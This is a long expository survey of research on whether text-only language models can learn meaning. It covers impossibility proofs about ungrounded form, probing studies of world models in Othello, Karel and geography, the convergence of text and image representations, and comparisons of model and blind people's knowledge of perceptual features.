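Some of what people count as understanding meaning doesn't require reference. A learner might be able to tell that two expressions mean the same thing without knowing what either refers to. Bender and Koller's dispute with Michael over unit tests was partly about this, and Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) made it a mathematical question in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*.

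Their learner can ask any number of questions, but each must be whether two expressions it chooses have the same value in a context it chooses. The answer is yes or no, and never reveals the value. This gives the learner an advantage over a model reading text, which can't choose which comparisons to see. The learner then has to write down a representation of each expression. From those representations alone, a second program must be able to tell whether any two expressions have the same value in any context. Merrill and colleagues call this emulating the language's meaning.

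Whether the learner can do this depends on whether the language is strongly transparent, meaning that each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. In ordinary arithmetic, "2+6" is always 8. Most programming languages aren't strongly transparent, because "x" can be 2 in one part of a program and 5 in another. English pronouns similarly refer to different things in different places.

For strongly transparent languages, the learner always succeeds. To represent an expression, it goes through possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, tests whether each has the same value as the expression, and stops at the first one that does. Two expressions therefore lead to the same string exactly when they have the same value. For example, "2+2" and "3+1" would both lead to "4".

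This result concerns conceptual role and doesn't establish what words refer to. The learner knows that "2+2" and "4" are equivalent, but not whether they stand for a number or a cherry. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning is the link between words and real objects, a system that sees only text can't learn it directly.

Without strong transparency, the task can become impossible. The proof uses a family of small programming languages, each with a secret number M, which may be infinite. A program in the language checks whether some finite number n is less than M. The learner has to represent the expressions "n is less than M" and "true" well enough to tell, for every n, whether they have the same value.

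Suppose M is infinite. The learner asks whether the two expressions match for n = 5, n = 80 and other values, and the answer is always yes. Eventually it must stop asking and write down its representations. Say the largest n it tried was 1,000. If M had been 1,001, it would have received the same answers and written down the same representations. But when n is 2,000, the expressions match in one language and not in the other, so the representations must fail for one of them. The same problem arises for any learner, because it must stop asking at some point. No program can emulate the meaning of every language in the family, so the task is uncomputable.

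Merrill and colleagues give an informal English version, in which "There is a number" is followed by a statement that some n is less than it. They say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder than code.

The result depends on a very strict requirement that the learner be right about every n, however large. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find the secret number quickly by repeatedly halving the range. For a limit of one million, that takes about 20 questions. People don't understand one another perfectly in every context either, and a person who didn't know the secret number would fail for the same reason as the machine. The theorem refutes the idea that enough unit tests must always reveal a language's meaning, but it gives much less reason to think that a model can't learn English well enough for ordinary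 purposes.

### Tests with a small logical language

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested whether real networks could do what the first theorem allows. They invented a language with the symbols T and F for true and false, ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not". They trained two small models on about 819 million equations between sentences with the same value, such as (T∧F) = (F∨F). One model predicted the next symbol, like GPT-2, and the other filled in gaps, like the 2019 model RoBERTa. Neither saw a sentence simply labelled true or false.

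The researchers also made a version of the language that wasn't strongly transparent. In it, (¬T) changed the meaning of T in a neighbouring part of the sentence, though the grammar stayed the same. They tested both models on new sentences, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Task | Language | GPT-2 type | RoBERTa type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell whether two sentences have the same value | transparent | 100.0% | 63.8% |
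| Tell whether two sentences have the same value | context-dependent | 82.5% | 49.7% |
| Give the value of one sentence | transparent | 97.0% | 95.4% |
| Give the value of one sentence | context-dependent | 91.1% | 50.4% |

For the comparisons, Wu and colleagues trained a probe on the models' internal states. The 82.5% is an average over five attempts, one of which scored about 50%. The scores also depended on how the training data presented the equals sign. With a simpler probe, the GPT-2 type scored 50.5% on the transparent language when the data systematically included neither equations such as a = a nor the same equation written both ways round. Including both raised this to 98.8%.

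Wu and colleagues present their results as an answer to Bender and Koller's claim that no pure language model could work out "three plus five". This is fair as a point about calculation, but the experiment also illustrates the permutation argument. Suppose T means false, F means true, ∧ means "or" and ∨ means "and", while ¬ keeps its meaning. Every equation in the transparent training data is still correct. In (T∧F) = (F∨F), for instance, both sides used to be false and are now both true. The model can complete every equation with the right symbol, but nothing in the 819 million equations shows whether T stands for truth or falsehood.

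Wu and colleagues then tested whether a probe could tell when replacing a name with a description changes the meaning of an English sentence. Yuri Gagarin was the first person in space, but someone who wants to meet Gagarin may not want to meet the first person in space if they don't know he was an astronaut. The replacement makes no difference in other sentences, since anyone who speaks Lao speaks the official language of Laos. Wu and colleagues combined both kinds of sentence so that the probe couldn't get the answer just by spotting the verb "wants". The probe scored 50.4% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.0% with the larger BERT model, no better than guessing.

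This shows only that the probe couldn't find the distinction in those models' representations of whole sentences. The models date from 2018 and 2019, so the result is weak evidence about the models of 2026. It also doesn't confirm the impossibility theorem, because the secret number problem has no finite solution, whereas people learn how "wants" works.

### How much the words leave open

Merrill and colleagues studied the values of expressions. Cheng and Cotterell ask about intended meaning, and they measure how much of it a reader could recover from a single utterance. Their starting point is the division of a listener's uncertainty into two parts, written as an equation:

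H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

M is the meaning the speaker intends, U is the utterance and C is the context. H is uncertainty, measured in bits, and the vertical line means "given". The uncertainty about the meaning when only the words are known equals the uncertainty that remains when the context is also known, plus the uncertainty that the context removes. Cheng and Cotterell assume that little uncertainty usually remains once the words and context are both known, because people generally understand each other.

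From this they derive a limit on how often anyone who has only the words can guess the meaning. If there are k possible meanings and p is the probability of guessing correctly, then

p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − h(p)) / log₂(k − 1)

where h(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is correct, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Because p is on both sides, the limit has to come from trying values until the two sides agree.

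Suppose a customer in a café wants one of four things, all equally likely, and whatever they say narrows these to two, still equally likely. For example, "The coffee is cold" might leave only "bring me a fresh cup" and "it's safe for the child to drink". The remaining uncertainty is 1 bit. With k = 4, log₂(k − 1) is about 1.58. At p = 0.81, h(p) is about 0.70, so the right-hand side is 1 − 0.30/1.58, which is also 0.81. Under the formula, then, a reader can be right at most 81% of the time.

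The highest possible accuracy is 50%, because the words leave two equally likely meanings. The formula gives a higher number because it depends only on the total uncertainty, which is one bit. The uncertainty would also be one bit if one meaning were 81% likely and the other three about 6% each, and a reader could then be right 81% of the time. The bound rules out 95% accuracy here, but it doesn't show that 81% is possible.

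For meanings on a continuous scale, such as shades of colour, Cheng and Cotterell offer a second bound, on how often a guess can come within a chosen distance of the right answer. Their proof divides the range of meanings into cells and assumes that any guess within that distance falls in the same cell as the right answer. This isn't always true, because a guess can be almost identical to the right shade of red but lie just across the border between two cells. The resulting bounds are therefore estimates, and a reader could in principle exceed them.

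### Invented symbols, missing pronouns and colours

Cheng and Cotterell first tested the bounds on invented languages. In six of these, speakers used 15 symbols for 10 meanings in 10 contexts. Ten of the symbols each had one fixed meaning. The meanings of the other five depended on the context, so that a symbol might mean 5 in one context and 6 in the next. The languages differed in how often speakers used these five. When speakers used only these, a reader without the context could be right only one time in ten. A small network trained on 10,000 examples did better as the symbols became more informative, but never exceeded the bound. Eight more languages, whose meanings were points in a square, gave similar results.

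These tests mostly confirm the mathematics, because the network had no way to get the missing information. The researchers built the languages so that the context held that information, and then withheld the context.

The Mandarin test used real speech from television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, so someone might ask a friend the equivalent of "Have chewing gum?" Cheng and Cotterell took 904,996 short subtitles, each with one pronoun either present or dropped, as it was in about 20% of them. They then trained small networks to use the internal states of six language models to predict which of 12 pronouns the speaker meant. Three of the models had learned from text and three from text and images.

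The ceiling on accuracy was about 94%. A crude method that copied the pronoun if it was in the subtitle, and otherwise guessed "I", was right 85% of the time, and none of the six models did much better. The pronoun appeared in about 80% of the subtitles, so the crude method got only about a quarter of the missing ones right. Learning from images made little difference, which is unsurprising because the models were given the subtitle and not the scene.

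A better model might beat the 94% ceiling without contradicting the theorem. Cheng and Cotterell describe the utterances as having 13 possible forms, one for each pronoun and one for a missing pronoun. But the models read the whole subtitle, and the other words can help. For example, if the line is a question about chewing gum, "you" is more likely than "I". The largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters, and they accept that leading models might do better.

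The colour test used a game in which two people see the same three coloured chips and one describes a chip for the other to pick. Cheng and Cotterell kept 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly and tried to predict the colour from the description alone. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.2 of the target, on a scale where each of a colour's three coordinates runs from 0 to 1. The estimated ceiling was 70%, and all six models scored below it. The descriptions were too varied to estimate the ceiling by counting, so Cheng and Cotterell used classifiers built on the models' own representations, which makes this the least independent of the tests.

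### Who the limit applies to

Cheng and Cotterell conclude that text-only systems learn "provably impoverished" representations of intended meaning, because a system can't learn what it can't represent. But this limit isn't specific to training or machines, and also applies to a person who has only the text. Someone who found "The coffee is cold" on a scrap of paper wouldn't know whether it was a complaint or a reassurance, but that wouldn't mean they didn't understand English.

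How a reader interprets a remark depends on the information they have at the time. Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of the context, and a model can read that if someone has written it down. If the transcript begins with a customer calling the waiter over, a text-only model can use this to recognise a complaint, as a human reader would. A novelist may add that the customer pushed the cup away, and the model could have learned from other novels what people usually want when they do that, even if it couldn't find an actual cup.

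## What models trained on text represent about the world

Even if text can't determine what words refer to, a model might still learn from it how the things they refer to are related, such as which cities are close together or which colours look alike. Researchers can test this by examining the numbers a trained network computes as it processes text. The best-known experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and used models far weaker than those of 2026. Much of the later work concerns how to interpret such results.

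### Reading and changing internal states

Researchers usually test what a model represents with a probe, a rule that estimates a fact from the model's internal numbers. Suppose a tiny model represents each city by a few numbers, and the first is 6.0 for Oslo, 3.0 for Cairo and −0.1 for Nairobi. Multiplying by 10 gives 60, 30 and −1, which are close to the cities' latitudes. The first number for Rome is 4.2, so the same rule puts Rome at 42 degrees north. That is correct to within a degree, although Rome wasn't used to find the rule. The model's numbers therefore contain information about latitude.

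Real models have thousands of numbers for each token, so software finds the rule. A common method chooses the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where A contains the model's internal states and Y the correct answers. The first term is the probe's squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise the answers. Researchers then score the probe on examples they kept back.

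A high probe score can be misleading. The probe is trained on correct answers, so it may learn to work out part of the answer itself instead of just reading it from the model. The score might also reflect something correlated with latitude, such as how often a city's name appears near "snow". And the model may never use the information the probe finds.

Researchers test whether the model uses this information by changing its internal state and observing the output. In the example, they could change Rome's number from 4.2 to 6.0 and ask the model which cities are about as far north as Rome. If it answered "Barcelona" before the change and "Helsinki" after, the number affects what the model writes.

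### A board game learned from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used both methods on the Othello network that Coelho Mollo and Millière cite. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves such as "C5, D6" therefore doesn't show each disc's current colour.

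The researchers trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received the name of each square as an arbitrary token and was given no rules or board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, they trained another network on data with no games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%.

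A probe could read the contents of each square from the network's internal state with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then altered the state so that the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, as they should if it was using this information. They averaged 0.12 wrong or missing moves per position, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the state alone. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network couldn't have been recalling similar games.

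A simpler probe, which only computed weighted sums, was wrong about more than 20% of squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that this probe had been trained to identify discs as black or white, while the network represented them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A simple probe trained on that distinction was right about 99.6% of squares. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers trained it to find the wrong property, which is another reason for caution about Wu and colleagues' failure to find the meaning of "wants".

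The network's representation of the board only partly explains its play. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves before it had correctly computed the whole board. They suggest it used shortcuts, since most empty squares are legal moves late in the game. Changing its representation of the board still changed its predictions, so it seems to have used that representation as well.

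*MetaOthello* (2026) makes the task harder by using different rules under which the same moves lead to different boards. Its working definition of a world model is an internal representation from which someone could reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. The Othello network has a world model by that definition, but the definition doesn't require the representation to refer to anything. If people played Othello with coins on a tiled floor, the network's internal state would describe that game equally well.

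### Programs for a robot

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, studied a case closer to language, because a program's instructions have meanings. They used Karel, a teaching language in which instructions such as "move" and "turnRight" steer a robot around a grid. They trained a model to predict the text of 500,000 random programs, each preceded by five examples of the grid before and after the program ran. The text never showed where the robot was while the program was running.

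Given new examples, the trained model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time. While the model was writing, the most powerful probe could read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle with a combined accuracy of 82%.

But the model might only have stored a list of the instructions it had written, leaving the probe to work out where they led. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the instructions meant, so that "turnRight" moved the robot forward, for example. They traced the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes on the original internal states. If those states had contained only a list of instructions, the probes should have read the new meanings as accurately as the old ones. Instead, accuracy fell from 79% to 67% for a medium-sized probe and from 82% to 76% for the most powerful one.

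So the model's internal states fit the real meanings better than the alternatives. But the second drop is small, which suggests that a powerful probe can do much of the interpreting itself. The control is useful because an ordinary test score would have hidden this problem.

The experiment also suggests how such representations arise. For the first half of training, only about 10% of the model's programs were correct, and at one point it wrote the same nine instructions whatever the examples showed. In the next quarter, its programs became more varied, but only about 25% were correct by the end. In the last quarter, that figure rose above 90%, and the probes' accuracy rose with it. Perhaps the model learned to track the robot because this helped it predict the programs. However, Jin and Rinard didn't alter the model's internal states, so they didn't directly test whether it used them.

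Their result supports Michael in his dispute with Bender and Koller over unit tests. The grids before and after each program served as tests, and nobody had to equip the model to recognise them as tests. But the grids were also text, so the model connected one kind of text to another.

### A map of the world

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Llama-2, a family of text-only models from Meta, represents where places are. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models and trained probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activations. They also trained probes to predict the years in which 37,539 historical figures died.

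They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The largest model scored 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death. It scored only 0.36 for locations within New York City, perhaps because many of them are obscure.

In a smaller Llama-2 model, the activity of a single unit went up or down with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they changed that unit's activity, the model predicted a different decade for sentences such as "It by Stephen King was written in 19". This is evidence that the model used the unit for dates, but it doesn't show that it used a map.

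Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that a model might have no map, only a record of which country each place was in. The probe could then learn where the countries were from the correct answers used to train it. They therefore trained probes with one country left out at a time and tested them on places in that country. On average, for each place tested, the probe's predictions for about 16% of other places were closer to that place's true location than its prediction for the place itself. The figure was 7% when the probe had been trained on other places in the country, and would be 50% by chance. The probes often put the missing country in roughly the right direction but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself had learned the geography.

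Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the tests with static word embeddings such as word2vec, which stay the same in every context. Averaging the embeddings of the words in a place's name uses no network and discards word order. He also tried embeddings of whole Wikipedia articles, which give each place or person a separate embedding even when several share a name. The table shows the results for items that had an article embedding.

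| Source of the numbers | R² for latitude | Median error, places | R² for year of death | Median error, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word embeddings (GloVe) | 0.48 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article embeddings | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama-2, smallest version | 0.89 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The words behind these scores are often ordinary. Names of places further east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while names of places further west were closer to the names of American universities, such as "ucla" and "purdue". None of these words directly gives a place's location, but a probe can combine thousands of such hints.

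Much of the score also comes from identifying the right country. Guessing the average position of places in the correct country would score 0.96 for latitude, which is better than Llama-2. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, the probes did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places, whichever source of numbers they used.

This is good evidence that a successful probe doesn't establish that a model has a map, but Llama-2 did contain some geography finer than a list of countries. Barenholtz removed everything that identified the country from the model's states and trained a new probe on what was left. The correlation between predicted and true latitude within countries was 0.55. It was still 0.46 after he also removed what the word embeddings could predict, so simple averages of words don't fully explain the finer geography. The tests used only the smallest Llama-2,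 and larger models may contain more.

Text contains a great deal of information about where places are. Barenholtz's result strengthens this claim, because word embeddings, like language models, are learned from text alone. But it weakens the contrast between "superficial statistics" and knowledge of the real world, because simple statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough geography.

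### Colours and compass directions

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, found a similar overlap for colour. They used CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly reflects how different they look to people. For each pair among 18 common English colour words, they compared the colours' similarity in this space with the words' similarity inside several language models.

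On a scale where 1 means the two rankings have the same order and 0 means they are unrelated, BERT scored up to 0.26. At that score, when BERT's numbers made one pair of colours more alike than another, human colour perception matched about 63% of the time. Broad groups accounted for most of the agreement. For instance, "violet" was close to "purple", "lavender" and "pink" in both rankings, but the order within such groups didn't match consistently.

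A simple table of which words occur together scored up to 0.17, and a set of static word embeddings scored 0.23. In a second test, Abdou and colleagues trained probes to predict the colours themselves, and subtracted the score the probes got when the colours were shuffled. BERT scored up to 0.76, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for the simpler methods. These differences look modest, especially with only 18 words, though Abdou and colleagues describe BERT as markedly better. The main finding is that text of any kind preserves part of the arrangement of colours.

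In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a text-only model could use this arrangement after learning what a few words stood for. They described small worlds in text. For directions, a world was a grid of zeros with a single 1, and a 1 in the top right corner meant "northeast". For colours, it was the three numbers computers use to specify one. They showed GPT-3 examples of some words, such as "north" and "east", and tested it on others, such as "south" and "west".

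The model might have seen tables of colour codes on the web. To control for this, the researchers rotated the worlds, so that every word stood for something different but the relations between the words stayed the same. They also made worlds with randomly assigned words. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when GPT-3 had one attempt at each word it hadn't seen in the examples.

| Words tested | Original world | Rotated worlds | Random world |
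|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |

GPT-3 did almost as well in the rotated worlds, so it wasn't just recalling colour codes or standard grids. It did worse when the relations between the words no longer held. GPT-2 models did little better than guessing at random among the direction words. Even GPT-3's scores were low, although the scoring was generous enough to accept "red" for "deep tuscan red". But the experiment is a real version of Michael's thought experiment, in which an octopus learns a few colours on land and works out the rest.

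The rotated worlds also illustrate the permutation argument. What GPT-3 had learned from text fitted every rotation about equally well, and only the examples showed it which way was north. Those examples were text too, so even after seeing them the model couldn't have identified north in the physical world.

### Do text models and image models converge?

Søgaard's argument about the radio relies on text and images having similar structure. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the broader "platonic representation hypothesis", named after Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of perfect forms. They predicted that as networks grow and learn from more data, they will converge on a shared representation of reality, whether they learn from text, images or sound.

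*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) explains how Huh and colleagues measured this and then tests it on far more data. The original measure used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, a vision model picks the 10 most similar images, and a language model picks the 10 captions most similar to the image's own caption. If three of those captions belong to images the vision model picked, that image scores 0.3. The final score is the average over all the images. The method compares only which items are neighbours, so the two models don't need to use the same numbers.

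With one vision model and one language model, Koepke and colleagues got a score of 0.135, well above the 0.01 expected by chance. But a collection of 1,024 pictures contains few close matches. If it has only a handful of cars, both models will pick them as neighbours of any other car. When the researchers searched among 15 million images and captions, the score fell to 0.008. In a large collection, the vision model can find cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car, so the two models reasonably pick different neighbours.

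Looking for 10 neighbours among millions is a stricter test than looking for 10 among a thousand, so some drop in agreement is unsurprising. Agreement stayed fairly stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection. But two vision models still agreed with each other on their 10 nearest neighbours in the larger collection, so the stricter test alone doesn't explain the drop between language and vision models. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also found that newer and stronger language models no longer matched vision models better, contrary to what Huh and colleagues' results had suggested.

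In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) criticise the measurements for a different reason. They show that simply making networks deeper or wider can raise similarity scores. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Text and image models still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between those items did not match. Gröger and colleagues call their more modest version of the hypothesis "Aristotelian", after Plato's pupil. Koepke and colleagues reply that in a collection of about a thousand items, even the nearest neighbours reflect only broad categories.

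These results pose a difficulty for Søgaard's radio, which has to match words to colours without any known pairs. Broad agreement between text and image models might be enough to match the words for animals with pictures of animals, but matching "beech" with beeches would require the finer details, on which the models agree least.

### Whether a map inside a model is about the world

Ellie Pavlick, who worked on both the colour study and the compass study, thinks experiments like these should decide the matter. As Xie and Alanwar summarise her view, it is premature to object that models lack symbols or grounding before researchers have worked out what the models' representations are like. On this view, whether a model has meanings depends partly on how it works inside, which nobody can infer from the fact that it learned from text.

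She is right about many of the claims sceptics have made. Probing and intervention showed that a network trained on lists of moves learned more than which moves tend to follow which, though it once seemed plausible that it would learn only that. Such experiments can also test one of Williams's conditions for representation, that a system's behaviour must depend on its internal relations.

Critics reply that a map inside a model is about the world only if something connects it to the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this objection to the platonic hypothesis, arguing that similar internal structure in different models isn't enough to establish what they represent. Philosophers call one form of the difficulty the disjunction problem. If an internal state becomes active for horses, and also for cows on a dark night, something has to make its response to a cow a mistaken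 representation of a horse rather than a correct representation of "a horse or a cow in the dark". Similarly, if a state in a language model correlates with both eastern places and British spelling, a probe for longitude will succeed without showing which of the two the state represents.

Barenholtz suggests testing places whose true locations differ from what their names and associations suggest. If a model's internal state matched a place's true location rather than its associations, and changing that state changed the model's answers about distance, it would be much harder to argue that the state represented only spelling.

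But no experiment on the network alone can answer the whole objection. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study which found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. A probe might recover a map of Middle-earth from a model trained on the novel, and the model might use that map to answer questions about journeys. The map would then pass the same tests as a map of France, even though people have travelled around France and written about it, whereas J. R. R. Tolkien made Middle-earth up. A model can learn from other text that Middle-earth is fictional, but whether its map is of a real place depends on how the text came to be written.

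## What words convey about the senses, and what images add

People write a great deal about where places are, so a model can pick up some geography from text. They seldom write that crows are black, because most of their readers have seen a crow. A learner that has only text might therefore miss much of what sighted people can see. People who have been blind since birth face a milder version of this problem, and psychologists have studied what they know about how things look.

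### What people born blind know

The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could teach a blind person about colour. He argued that a blind person might learn to say that marigolds are yellow while believing that "yellow" described their texture. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) cites earlier research that contradicts him. Kelli, a blind four-year-old, knew that physical objects have colours but ideas don't, and that people can perceive colours only with their eyes. Blind adults know that red is more like orange than like blue. Many also share associations such as "red is hot", according to *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025).

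Kim and colleagues tested the extent of this knowledge. They gave cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, to 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults. Participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The researchers compared which animals people had put together. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

| Sorted by | Blind group and sighted group | Average blind person and sighted group | Average sighted person and sighted group |
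|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Sighted people sorted polar bears, sheep and swans into a white pile, and pigs and flamingos into a pink one. The blind group's piles showed no such pattern. In another task, 15 of the 20 blind participants correctly judged elephants to be bigger than rhinos, but only the sighted participants consistently ranked bears as bigger than cows.

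The blind participants' answers suggest that they inferred an animal's covering from the kind of animal it is. Half of them thought that hippos have fur, as most mammals do, and 55% said that sharks have scales, as most fish do. Most sighted people said that sharks have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

Sighted people also found colour the easiest feature to describe. They labelled their colour piles in a word or two, but needed long and inconsistent descriptions for shape. If blind people learned about appearances mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. This works fairly well for shape and texture but badly for colour, because very different animals, such as polar bears and swans, can be the same colour.

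But people rarely mention some features that are easy to describe. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, searched a corpus of 750 million words of film and television subtitles for the same 30 animals. When a speaker gave an animal a colour, it was the animal's usual colour only 25% of the time. For 23 of the 30 animals, the most frequent colour was an unusual one, as in "white elephant". They add that people have to learn what kind of thing an animal is before they can infer anything from its kind, and that blind people probably learn this from language too.

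This is a good explanation of the colour result, and the same bias affects the text that language models learn from. But models are trained on far more language than anyone hears, including encyclopedias and children's books that do mention grey elephants.

People can also know an object's colour without using it to group objects. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour when asked to sort them into groups.

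### Guessing how colourful a book is

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) tested colour knowledge that people can work out by reasoning. They asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and bright colours were useful for only one object in each pair.

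Both groups gave more colours to objects like the fairy tale book. A blind participant explained that such books are for children and that "colors grab a kid's attention". On average, a blind person's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a separate group of sighted people, compared with 0.72 for a sighted person's. So blind people can get quite close to sighted people's answers when there is a reason for an object's colours, even if nobody has told them what the object looks like.

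The answers of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted people. When the researchers looked only at the difference within each pair, GPT-4 agreed more with the blind group (0.60) than with the sighted group (0.23, which could be due to chance). It explained one answer by referring to the manuals "I've seen".

People born blind learn from more than text, since they have four other senses and talk with people in person. They can learn "round" and "smooth" by touch, then use these words to understand descriptions of things they have never handled. Their success with colour is still impressive, because nobody can feel or hear a colour, but they learned about it through other words they already understood.

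The same applies even to Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer. She could see and hear until an illness at 19 months, and she never lost touch or smell. By her own account, she understood what words were for when her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled "water" into one of her hands while water from a pump ran over the other. This is a clear case of what Harnad calls learning a word directly, so her later mastery of English doesn't show what a learner could get from text alone.

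### Size, danger and the similarity of sounds

Even simple word embeddings contain some knowledge of what things are like. The McGovern Institute's *What words can convey* describes a way of extracting it that Gabriel Grand, Idan Blank and colleagues published in 2022. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, and no single one stands for size, so the researchers drew a line from "small" to "large" and found the point on it nearest to each animal.

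In a made-up example with two dimensions, suppose "small" is at (1, 0) and "large" is at (4, 4). The line from "small" to "large" runs in the direction (3, 4), which has length 5, so a word at (x, y) has the position (3x + 4y)/5 along it. If "tiger" is at (2, 5), "dolphin" at (6, 2) and "mouse" at (1, 1), their positions are 5.2, 5.2 and 1.4. If "safe" is at (3, 1) and "dangerous" at (3, 4), only y matters along the line between them, and the positions of the three animals, in the same order, are 5, 2 and 1. Tigers and dolphins therefore have the same position for size but are far apart for danger, although their coordinates are unchanged.

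Across more than 50 pairings of a category with a scale, such as animals with size, the real embeddings ordered words much as human volunteers did. This is unusually clean evidence of what text alone can convey, because the embeddings were built only from counts of which words occur together. But people have practical reasons to write about how big and dangerous animals are, so these scales are a fairly easy test.

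Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues studied perception more directly in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023). They imagine explorers reaching a planet whose inhabitants have gone, leaving only a huge archive of text, and ask how much of the inhabitants' perceptual world the explorers could recover. They used three OpenAI models in place of the archive. They described pairs of stimuli in writing, for example giving colours as the six-character codes used on web pages, and asked the models how similar the two stimuli in each pair were. They then compared the models' ratings with judgments from people who had seen, heard or tasted the real thing.

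| Judgments of | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre of instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because the human participants agreed little with each other, which left little agreement for a model to match. When the researchers split the participants into two groups, the correlation between the groups' judgments was only 0.46 for consonants, compared with 0.90 for pitch.

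Like Western listeners, the models rated two notes an octave apart as more alike than some notes that are closer together. A system that only compared frequencies would miss this, but one trained on text about music theory might not, and GPT-4 mentioned octaves when asked to explain its ratings. Loudness is a weaker test, because a system could do well by comparing decibel figures without any understanding of what a sound is.

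Marjieh and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on how much language conveys about perception, but that would follow only if the models had no other source of information. Every prompt included three human ratings as examples, and GPT-4 had also learned from images. The older GPT-3 had not learned from images, but it still scored above 0.6 for pitch, loudness and colour.

How much a text conveys about a sense also depends on its language. Xie and Alanwar cite a comparison of 20 languages in which smell was usually the hardest sense to put into words. One exception is Jahai, a language of hunter-gatherers in Malaysia, which has about a dozen words for kinds of smell. Its speakers name smells as consistently as they name colours. English speakers tend to name a smell's source, as in "it smells like bananas". A model trained on Jahai might learn more about smell than one trained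 on the same amount of English, though there is surely too little written Jahai to test this.

### Smelling a flower and kicking a ball

The largest comparison, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), used about 4,400 English words that thousands of people had already rated. Some questions were about feelings and general impressions, such as how exciting "flower" is or how easy it is to imagine. Others were about how much people experience a flower through each of six senses, including touch and smell, or through actions with five parts of the body.

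The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini the same questions. The models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers changed the questions to ask how much "human beings" experience each thing. They then checked, for each model and each feature, whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

| Kind of feature | Comparisons in which the model did no worse than another person |
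|---|---|
| Feelings and general impressions | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Actions | 2 of 20 |

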